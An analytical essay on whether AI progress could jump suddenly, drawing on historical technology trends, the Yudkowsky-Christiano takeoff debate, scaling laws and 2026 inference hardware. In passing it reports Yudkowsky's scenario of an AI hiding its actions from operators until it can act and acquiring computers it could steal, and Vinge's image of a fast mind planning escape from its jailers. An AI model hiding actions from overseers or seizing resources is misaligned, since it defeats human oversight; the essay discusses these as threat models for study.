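AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because a long record exists for them and the biggest civilian ship three years earlier had been only slightly bigger than the largest warship. By an old measure of cargo capacity, the record warship grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990. That put it 416 years ahead of the trend between those two warships if the trend was exponential, and nearly 1,800 years ahead if it was linear.

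Neither curve fits the data especially well. Ship size was accelerating, and a hyperbola follows it more closely. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a roughly straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted size becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead of this curve in 1858, which is the most that a ship of any size could have been that year.

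The hyperbola, which rises to infinity, failed soon afterwards, but nobody in 1858 could have been sure that it would fail so soon. AI Impacts leans towards straight lines and exponentials mainly because they are more common in technology. The choice of curve could matter a great deal for AI. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development expects progress to bend upward like the hyperbola, and even a very large jump is only slightly above such a curve, so two people could watch the same intelligence explosion and disagree about whether it contained a discontinuity.

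In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere counts how long the rest of the industry took to build a longer ship than the *Great Eastern*, which was 41 years. This method needs no assumption about the earlier trend, but it only works in hindsight.

Sempere also measured the time people have needed to travel around the Earth, and his results depended heavily on whether he counted the hours or the percentage saved. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the journey time counts equally. The percentage measure is easier to defend, because a straight line through the earlier records would eventually have predicted negative journey times.

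### Looking for a base rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one large and robust discontinuity. This isn't the chance that any given technology will have one, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data. It chose them from about ninety suggestions, which it gathered by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online for images of abrupt-looking graphs. About fifty suggestions were still waiting to be investigated when the group described its methods in 2019.

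AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Even that needs some care, because the researchers covered certain trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it. There is also no natural list of trends to sample from. A cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, could be measured by output per minute, output per worker, cost or injuries, and a single invention might produce a jump in one of these and none in the rest. (The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained no jump of more than ten years.)

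Sempere tried to get closer to a base rate by examining 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their discontinuities. He read briefly about each and judged for himself whether its history included a discontinuity. He thought 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the sample.

He then guessed that about a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 out of 50. This guess has a little support, because the AI Impacts study had included eight of his technologies and found a large and robust jump in three of them. Technologies that had a big jump took an average of 88 years to reach it, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever came later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year.

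For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to about a 30% chance that it is the kind of technology that has a large and robust discontinuity. If it is, he put the chance of one at about 2% a year, which gives 0.6% a year overall. He raised the estimate partly because GPT-3, then recent, might have been a discontinuity for language models, though other readers disputed this. He said he had not reached the numbers in a principled way. They cover a jump at any point in AI's history, so the chance of one just as machines reach human level must be lower, unless something about that moment makes a jump more likely.

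Sempere's individual ratings are easy to dispute. One of his 12 big cases is the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, invented in 1959, yet the economist William Nordhaus's figures show computing power per dollar growing at almost the same rate before and after it. He also counts the printing press as big, but AI Impacts does not list it as robust, because book prices had fallen about as far shortly before, when paper replaced parchment. Sempere objects that a test for robustness excludes real jumps that left poor records. The true rate could be higher or lower than his estimate, but a discontinuity at some point in a technology's life does not look especially rare.

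The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change is nearly useless for judging the risks of AI. He argues that with enough archives, variables and hindsight, a researcher can make almost any development look continuous. Coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve. He would rather ask whether a change was abrupt for other large groups and the decisions they had to make, as it was for the Aztecs even though European shipbuilding may have advanced gradually.

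Sempere replied that he had not smoothed over abrupt changes. He counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it in several steps during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and because it made German submarines much less effective. If he had wrongly classified some big jumps as smaller changes, the true share would be above 24%. This answers the charge of bias, but Gwern's point about who experiences the change still holds. A smooth trend gives a government useful warning only if somebody is following it and understands where it leads.

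### When a new medium took over

Brains and computers are made of different things, so the closest precedents for a jump between them are cases where one physical medium replaced another. Several of the ten large jumps were of this kind, and they did not all have the same cause.

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first telegraph cable worked for only a few weeks and took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster. AI Impacts had expected a jump to be more likely on such a narrow measure, because it excludes technologies that worked only on land. A broader measure, the capacity of communication links multiplied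 by their length, shows no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015.

The new medium's advantage also came in stages. If we include the time needed to send the text, a 140-character message crossed the first cable at an effective 455 knots, about 32 times the speed of the fastest ship. The cable of 1866 carried it at about 35,000 knots, nearly 80 times the speed of the first cable. Both cables used electricity, and the improvement came from better engineering.

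John Alcock and Arthur Brown's 1919 flight is the clearest case, because aircraft had been improving in public for 16 years. Their converted bomber crossed the Atlantic at an average of 106 knots, about four times the record for an ocean liner, and AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of the trend. If AI Impacts had treated the growth in liner speeds as exponential, the figure would have been about 100 years. But the airspeed record did not jump in 1919. It rose from 1903 to 1976 with only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956.

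Grace attributes the difference to range. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners would reach in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster while their range slowly grew, but they didn't affect the record for Atlantic crossing speed until 1919.

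The size of such a jump follows from simple arithmetic. If both speeds rise in straight lines and start out about equal, then

years ≈ years of waiting × (new medium's yearly gain / old medium's yearly gain − 1)

Aircraft gained about 5 knots a year between 1903 and 1919, while liners had been gaining about 0.22. Over sixteen years, the difference adds up to nearly 350 years of progress at the liners' rate, which is almost the whole jump. This is a rough calculation, because the aircraft's starting speed of 30 miles an hour was a top speed over a short hop and the liners' figure is an average over an ocean. But it shows that the jump required no sudden advance in aircraft, only that they improve much faster than liners while something kept them from competing on the ocean crossing.

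The telegraph fits the same pattern. It already worked on land, and the obstacle was laying a cable across an ocean, which took five attempts between 1857 and 1866. The ballistic missile is a more extreme case. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to be going fast enough at the start to reach its target. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest recorded delivery by aircraft was 288 knots, so any missile that could make the crossing would break the record by a factor of more than 20.

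Grace notes that a careful observer could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and physics fixed the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent. The observer would have had to look at the separate trends for rockets, because the record for crossing the Atlantic showed no sign of the jump.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of the pattern

Nuclear weapons came with much less warning. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at around 7,000 years. Nuclear weapons also had a threshold to cross, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Unlike aircraft, though, they had not been improving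 unnoticed before they crossed it.

Late discovery probably mattered more. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally didn't think they were possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised it could, which suggests that they had been worth building before anyone knew about them. The Manhattan Project then cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The hardware gap doesn't fit this pattern well, because writers have been listing the advantages of computers over brains for decades and companies already spend heavily to exploit them. A similar surprise in AI would have to come from a principle of intelligence that nobody has noticed yet.

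It is also unclear whether the first nuclear weapons were any cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destructive energy. AI Impacts sees this as an example of a general pattern, which it illustrates with guns in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the guns would cost so much more that their value for money would barely change.

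The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that people can foresee the threshold and cross it by spending money. The historical evidence for it is mixed. Liner companies competed hard for the Atlantic speed record and improved it in small steps, which weakly supports the idea that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest. But pilots also competed to make the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for which a newspaper had offered a large prize, and the speed record still jumped when they succeeded.

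AI resembles aircraft before 1919 in one respect. Computers were far ahead of brains in serial speed, reliable memory and ease of copying long before they could hold a conversation. If machines still lack an ability they need to use those advantages, as aircraft lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, the advantages could all take effect at about the time machines acquire it. One candidate is the ability to keep a long plan on course without human help. But most intellectual work, unlike an ocean crossing, is useful even when only partly done. A program that can do a third of a job already saves someone time, so its advantages start to show in the figures well before it can do the rest. For a jump like the one in 1919, partial versions of the missing ability would have to be nearly worthless, and the ability would have to improve slowly enough for computers to build up a large lead in other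 respects first.

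## From a hardware gap to a sudden jump: the argument premise by premise

Anyone who expects the hardware gap to produce a sudden jump in AI has to believe that computers, like aircraft before 1919, have large advantages that they cannot yet use. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Computers escape the physical limits on the brain.
2. A mind with fewer physical limits can be much more able.
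3. So the ceiling for machines is far above the human level.
4. Once software is good enough, the machine's physical advantages all take effect together.
5. Until then, no slightly worse system has been using them.
6. So ability jumps.

Step 1 is reasonably secure, since a data centre can have far more power and space than a brain. If step 2 also holds, step 3 follows. Carlsmith claims no more than step 3 in the sentence about the eventual possibility of dramatic differences.

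### Two histories with the same ceiling

A ceiling on capability doesn't determine how fast machines approach it. Suppose a typical human expert scores 100 and computer hardware permits scores of up to 10,000. In two imagined histories, machines start at 25 and their score doubles every five years.

In the first history, the trend continues undisturbed, and machines reach 100 after ten years and 6,400 after forty. In the second, the trend is the same until the tenth year, when a research group finds an algorithm that makes much better use of existing chips. Its first system scores 6,400, which is six doublings above the trend, a discontinuity of 30 years.

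A writer who compared brains with computers at the start would have listed the same differences in both histories and inferred the same ceiling. The scores also match for the first nine years, so they would not have shown which history was under way. The histories differ in how much of the hardware's potential the systems were already using in the ninth year.

The jump therefore depends on steps 4 and 5. Good software has to start using the hardware advantages together, and earlier software has to have left them mostly unused. A pocket calculator already makes full use of a chip's speed and reliability, but only on a very narrow range of tasks. If software widens that range a little at a time, each new system applies the same advantages to a few more tasks, and ability rises gradually.

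### Brain size and ability

Step 2 is partly an empirical claim, and variation in human brain size offers a weak test of it. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Most reasonable analyses of the data gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37. Selective reporting probably inflated the result somewhat.

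A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. If the link were entirely causal, someone whose brain was one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3.6 IQ points higher (the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points). *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review article, cites a similar correlation of 0.276 from a single sample of 18,426 British adults. It also notes that men and women differ substantially in brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

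In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how far an AI could improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that a brain 25% larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than his colleagues, and he evidently did not need a brain twice the normal size.

Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of brain sizes. Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, reanalysed an experiment on 421 animals from 41 species. A researcher hid a reward under one of three identical cups, and the animal had to choose a cup immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. Species with larger brains chose better, while brain size relative to body size made no detectable difference. The effect of absolute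 brain size was borderline in the full sample after a correction for multiple tests, but strong in the 11 species with at least ten animals each. Among those 11, larger-brained species did better even with no delay, when memory should hardly matter, so the test probably also measured attention.

Other evidence is more mixed. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial" after decades of research. It cites a study of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted problem-solving success, the opposite of what van Schaik and colleagues found for primate memory. According to *Whatever you want*, a paper on inconsistent results in this field, body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates. Elephants have larger brains than people, so size alone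 is clearly not enough for human-level cognitive ability.

Comparisons between species' brains therefore give step 2 some support, but they can't isolate the effect of hardware, because species with larger brains usually also differ in wiring, body and way of life.

### Scaling laws

Trained models allow a cleaner test, because engineers can keep a network's design nearly fixed and change only its size, its data and the amount of computation used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict the next fragment of a text. Prediction error fell smoothly as computation grew. When the model and its data grew in suitable proportion, each tenfold increase in computation cut the error by about a tenth, which works out to a cut of roughly 30% for a thousandfold increase.

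Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier DeepMind model and trained on about four times as much text. It performed better with the same amount of computation. So the capability gained from hardware depends on how well people know how to use it, and a scaling law describes a particular method of training rather than a fixed relationship between computation and intelligence.

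These results are partly dated, because the curves describe learning to predict text, and by 2025 developers were also getting gains from longer inference. The broader principle that more computing power brings more ability has held up better than the particular formulas, and in 2026 Genewein and colleagues still expected it to hold.

This is the best evidence for step 2, since extra hardware reliably produces a better model of the same kind. But it concerns prediction error, and a smooth fall in error can produce a steep rise in the number of tasks a model completes. For example, if a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time completes about one attempt in a thousand. When its accuracy rises to 90% per step, it completes about one in three.

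Reliable returns on hardware also make a jump less likely in one respect. AI Impacts points out that if extra hardware generally brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a lot of it by the time their systems approach human level. The gains would arrive all at once only if developers suddenly became able to obtain them. Stronger evidence for step 2 therefore gives more reason to doubt step 5, the claim that earlier systems left the advantages unused.

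### Why humans pulled ahead of other apes

The gulf between humans and chimpanzees seems to be an evolutionary counterexample to this gradualism, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite it in their case for thresholds. The two lines separated only about seven million years ago, which is recent for animal evolution.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute over this example, describes two roughly fourfold increases in neuron count, from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans. The first had fairly dull results, while the second came with language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If the 500 million years of animal intelligence are scaled to the decades of AI research since 1955, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of research, though the essay calls this comparison forced.

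Yudkowsky's inference from the example doesn't depend on the exact dates or neuron counts. He and Christiano argued about it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long written exchange in which Yudkowsky comments passage by passage on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasons that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape brain must have made many kinds of thinking possible together. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He says there are places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". AI researchers might come across such a place too.

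#### Christiano's reply

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at. Evolution gradually improves the traits that help animals reproduce, but other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. Chimpanzees were never under much pressure to invent tools, do science or build on each other's knowledge, so it would not be surprising if some simple change made them much better at all three.

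Evolution also doesn't favor traits for benefits that come only later. Accumulated knowledge has been very valuable to human groups, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation. But AI developers want useful systems from the start and will adopt any simple change that makes a system more useful. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to improve much more steadily than that of apes did.

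Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Sales could jump like this only because the company had neglected something obvious for so long, which a business that cared about profit would not have done.

If this reply is right, AI Impacts argues, breeders selecting apes for human-like success could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like people but somewhat less capable. The jump argument depends on the assumption that there would be no such slightly worse systems. AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains most of the difference between humans and apes, since language lets a group pool what its members discover.

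Yudkowsky calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because it shows that AI development differs from evolution but gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress. He concedes that the path should look somewhat different when people aim for generality, and that the first general systems may be cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. But he argues that the human example still proves a widely general design exists, and that researchers might find it before narrower systems change the economy.

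#### Ngo's criticism

Richard Ngo, who also writes on AI safety, examined Christiano's reply more closely in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He split it into two claims. He put roughly 50% on the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and only about 30% on the claim that people continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems.

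On the first claim, Ngo considers three explanations of why other animals have so little culture. Culture may not be very useful to a species until its general and social skills are nearly human (40%). It may be useful, but evolution may not select for it directly (45%), or it may be too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). Christiano's reply fits the second explanation best. The other two suggest that an important ability can appear rapidly once other abilities are in place, even if someone has been trying to build it all along.

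A model of copying shows how the first explanation could work. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of copies lasts ten steps on average before it breaks, and at 95% it lasts twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention can double how long a skill survives, and the benefit keeps growing as errors become rarer.

Ngo's doubts about the second claim concern how well people can guide AI development. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in the book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted the benefits of culture for chimpanzees without having seen it in humans. In modern AI, the training process also determines most of a system's details, which people understand poorly. Developers may overlook an important ability, or want it but not know how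 to specify it as a training objective. They would then select for whatever is easy to measure, somewhat as evolution did.

Ngo also suggests that the effect of the hardware gap depends on whether computing power and new ideas are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in computing power smooths over the irregular arrival of ideas. If they are complements, an idea that arrives late is combined with more hardware and produces a larger jump. Ngo leans towards complements for recent AI but says he is very uncertain. The whole exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off.

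Ngo's 30% may be too demanding a test. Christiano's argument requires only that developers reward useful systems at each stage, not that they find every simple improvement. An ability that brings a large benefit even in a crude form will then usually attract money and effort early. Ngo's examples count more against the argument where the crude form brings no benefit, or where nobody knows what to look for.

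#### A change that may happen only once

If culture explains most of the human lead, AI may already have had an equivalent boost. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, observes that before humans, death wiped out what each generation had learned, so only genes carried information forward. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly start to apply far more widely.) Humans avoided that loss by passing on knowledge. This loss never limited language models to the same degree, because their training data contains much of what people have written down.

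Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection in 2013. Humans are more numerous than chimpanzees, communicate better and have better brains, and the more of the difference one of these explains, the less the others can explain. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have crossed, the gain from crossing it may not repeat. But people pass on knowledge slowly and lose some of it along the way, so they may be barely over the threshold, and minds that could transfer whole skills might gain much more. Alternatively, most of the benefit may come from the first small step. Yudkowsky cites the printing press as a hint that later steps can matter too, since the industrial revolution followed it.

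The ape example shows that a modest change in design can have vast consequences when selection has favored something else. That is a reason to take a jump seriously, but a single case can't show how often such changes occur or whether one is still to come in AI. The example is also poor evidence about hardware. If two fourfold increases in neurons had such different effects, something other than the number of neurons must explain most of the difference.

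### Hardware in Yudkowsky's own argument

Yudkowsky agrees, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he calls most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees "almost certainly algorithmic". Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so he thinks humans would have evolved much faster if enlarging an ancestral brain fourfold had been enough. He expects better algorithms to matter more than faster processing, and writes that sped-up humans would not count as superintelligences.

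His typical scenario follows the same logic. An AI improves its own code, or makes better use of computers it already has or can quickly rent or steal, and gains a large advantage over people before anyone has to build a new chip factory. He avoids relying on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, because waiting years for better chips would be too slow.

Hardware still plays a secondary role. Yudkowsky argues that if ancestral humans had gained little from extra thinking, more efficient brain algorithms would have let them do the same thinking with smaller brains that used less energy. Brains grew instead, even though the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Better algorithms could likewise make additional computer hardware more valuable, which is Ngo's case of complements.

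Yudkowsky also allows that more computing power alone could start a take-off. Somebody might take a design that can already improve itself a little and run it on 100,000 times as much hardware, much as physicists made a nuclear pile self-sustaining by adding more of the same uranium bricks. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is. In the 2021 exchange, he imagines researchers finding the right combination of parts for general intelligence. They could then make the artificial brain 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

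In both texts, the hardware gap makes a jump larger, but the jump usually begins with a discovery about algorithms. Someone could accept every ratio between transistors and neurons without accepting that such a discovery is coming. Proof that chips have little room left to improve would also not refute most of Yudkowsky's case.

His 2013 judgement that software had always contributed more to AI than hardware now looks less certain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper computation and higher spending have together contributed slightly more to growth over the last decade than better algorithms have, and that they have done so gradually and at great expense.

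### Whether a slightly worse system comes first

The dispute about apes matters mainly because of step 5. Christiano's central claim is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this one will already transform the world. In support, he argues that if a developer could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have made enormous profits by spending half as much on a less capable system that radically changed the world.

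Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether the earlier system would have been useful enough to attract that money. Yudkowsky accepts that a precursor will exist, but denies that 95% of the technology brings 95% of the ability, or even 10% of the effect. He says the Go program AlphaGo added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. He also argues that an AI able to hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, while one able to hide all of them could act. And a system that is good at improving itself might appear days after a mediocre one, though the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth through self-improvement could continue for long.

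These are different kinds of jump. AlphaGo is a claimed discontinuity in ability, the kind step 5 requires. An AI that starts to act once it can hide completely may have become only slightly more capable, so the jump is in its behaviour and its effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal takes notice, and the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI's ability grows at a constant rate, but people who weren't measuring it would be just as surprised as by a sudden jump in ability.

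One argument for step 4 is that jobs require several skills at once. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace human drivers everywhere. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars became common. But this assumes that the car replaces the driver in one go. If cars first help human drivers notice bicycles, safety starts improving earlier and the later jump is smaller.

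A single missing principle of intelligence would avoid that problem, because it would have no useful part to sell in advance. AI Impacts also considers this possibility and finds the argument weak for now. People have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large discontinuities, so a defender needs a reason to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to produce jumps. A jump is still possible, and according to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano himself gives a fast take-off about a one in three chance.

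## What faster thinking would add

Good software might one day let a machine use all its physical advantages at once, and the effects of speed are the easiest to picture. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, describes two other forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The notes compare speed and collective superintelligence using the example of looking up a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

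Bostrom's simplest example is an uploaded human mind on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description. At 10,000 times human speed, the mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but a dropped teacup would seem to it to take hours to fall. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Such a mind might finish a thesis in pure mathematics in an afternoon, but one in biology would take longer because cells would still grow at their normal rate.

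### A sped-up dog

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) doubts that a dog's mind would gain any human insight by running much faster, even at a million times the normal rate, when it would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. He calls a sped-up human-level mind "weakly superhuman" and expects strong superhumanity to be profoundly different. Bostrom similarly suggested on the website Edge in 2009 that better designs and learning algorithms may matter even more than processing power and memory.

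The example of the sped-up dog shows that speed can't make up for a missing ability. It is weaker evidence about a mind that already has human abilities, because a person with a thousand extra years could learn new subjects, keep notes and build tools. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the others, so a fast mind might use its extra time to work out how to become a better one. Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind running much faster, would be impossible to contain. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would have years of subjective time to plan an escape.

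Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that simulated agents would not notice a speedup from inside their simulation. Suppose a computer runs a virtual world with intelligent agents in it, and someone moves the simulation to a machine a thousand times faster. The agents now think a thousand times faster, but everything around them speeds up by the same factor. They have the same thoughts and make the same decisions in the same order. They could detect the change only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to have slowed down.

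If only the agent speeds up, it can think for longer about each thing it observes, which should lead to better decisions, but it also receives less new information per hour of its own time. Hutter suspects that an agent can learn only so much from limited information, however long it thinks. Some problems also have a best possible answer, so a faster processor would help a perfect player of noughts and crosses move sooner but not play better.

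Hutter's argument shows that the benefit of faster thinking depends on the difference in pace between a mind and whatever it deals with. Speed would still matter to people outside the simulation, who would see centuries of virtual history pass in months. An AI working in the human world would have more time to think about each event, but the wait for the next one would also seem longer to it.

### Why a fast clock does not make a fast mind

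Yudkowsky and Soares derive their figure of 10,000 times human speed for minds on existing chips from a ratio of about ten million between the rates at which transistors switch and neurons fire. They divide this ratio by a thousand because they suppose that reproducing the effect of one neural pulse takes a thousand transistor switches in sequence. Their calculation leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron fires, but they would be surprised if that needed a much longer sequence.

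The estimate concerns what transistors could do in a suitable circuit. A present-day language model runs far more slowly, mainly because its parameters are stored in one place and the arithmetic happens in another. The model can read a whole prompt in one pass. But *Optimus* (2026), a paper on running such models efficiently, explains that the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A thousand-token answer typically takes a thousand passes in a row, and on every pass the chip has to fetch all the parameters that the model uses for that token.

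Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the resulting limit for a single stream of text:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of the parameters read for each token

Nvidia's B200 chip can read 8 terabytes a second from its memory. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and stores each parameter in one byte, the chip can read them all at most 80 times a second, which limits the model to 80 tokens a second. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second, so the model would be at most about 25 times faster.

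A two-gigahertz clock ticks 25 million times while the chip produces one of those tokens, but the arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that time. By Patel and Singh's figures, a B200 can perform about 280 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Writing a single stream of text requires only one or two operations per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's computing power goes unused.

Real systems often fall short even of this limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested small models producing one stream of output at a time and found that Nvidia's H100 used only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower L4 used 81%. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to delays in the CPU that sends it instructions.

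Engineers have several ways to raise the limit. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight doubles it. Some models contain many specialised sub-networks and use only a few for each token, so fewer parameters have to be read. A small, fast model can also guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass.

Developers can also split a model across many chips that read their shares at the same time. Davies, Crago and colleagues calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) that a model with 405 billion parameters could write 86 tokens a second on eight chips and 776 on 128. Sixteen times as many chips made it only nine times faster because the chips have to stop and combine their results several times in each layer of the network. Davies and colleagues think that future hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second per user, but that 10,000 would require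 smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms.

The same 128 chips could produce 337,000 tokens a second in total if they served about 12,000 users at 28 tokens a second each. Each time the chips read the model's parameters, they can use them for many streams at once, so such hardware is far better suited to running many copies at moderate speed than one copy at very high speed.

### The fastest models of 2026

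Specialised chips have pushed the speed of single streams well beyond the worked example.

| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | Up to 16,960 | About 5,300 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | About 1,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion, with only some used per token | Cerebras | 981 | About 300 |

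The Gemma figure comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which sent the system one request at a time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the next-fastest public service ran the model at 870 tokens a second, while Nvidia reached 10,996 in its own demonstration. The hardware keeps all the parameters in memory on the chips, which is much faster than separate memory but takes up far more space. Each chip holds only about half a gigabyte, so even this fairly small model needs around 62 of them, and a very large one would need more than a thousand.

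Together, those 62 chips could read the whole model about 300,000 times a second, roughly a hundred times the rate that Artificial Analysis measured, so memory bandwidth is evidently no longer the main limit. The remaining delay presumably comes from calculations that must run in sequence and from passing results between chips, which takes 350 nanoseconds each time.

Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory on it. The Kimi result, reported in *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026), shows that very large models can also run at high speeds. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark was running at over 1,200 tokens a second by February, according to a company statement that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

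Taalas goes furthest. The company etches a finished model's parameters permanently into the chip, so there is nothing to fetch, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. This is the closest commercial equivalent to the hard-wired brain circuits that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, and, as they point out, fixed wiring cannot learn. Users can make small adjustments to the model, but replacing it means making a new chip, which takes two months according to Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained*.

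In all three cases, speed requires giving up size or flexibility, and the fastest model in the table is also the smallest. Comparing a model's writing speed with human speech also doesn't show how much faster it thinks, because people do much of their thinking without words and current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 300 times faster than a person speaks, but needs ten times as many words to solve a problem, solves it 30 times faster.

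### When only part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program, applies equally to a project in which only the thinking gets faster. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-week project consists of nine weeks of thinking and one week of waiting for cells to grow, so that *p* is 0.9. A mind 50 times faster would finish the thinking in about 30 hours and the project in just over eight days, an overall speedup of 8.5 times. A mind ten million times faster would finish the thinking in half a second, but the cells would still take a week, so the overall speedup would be only ten times.

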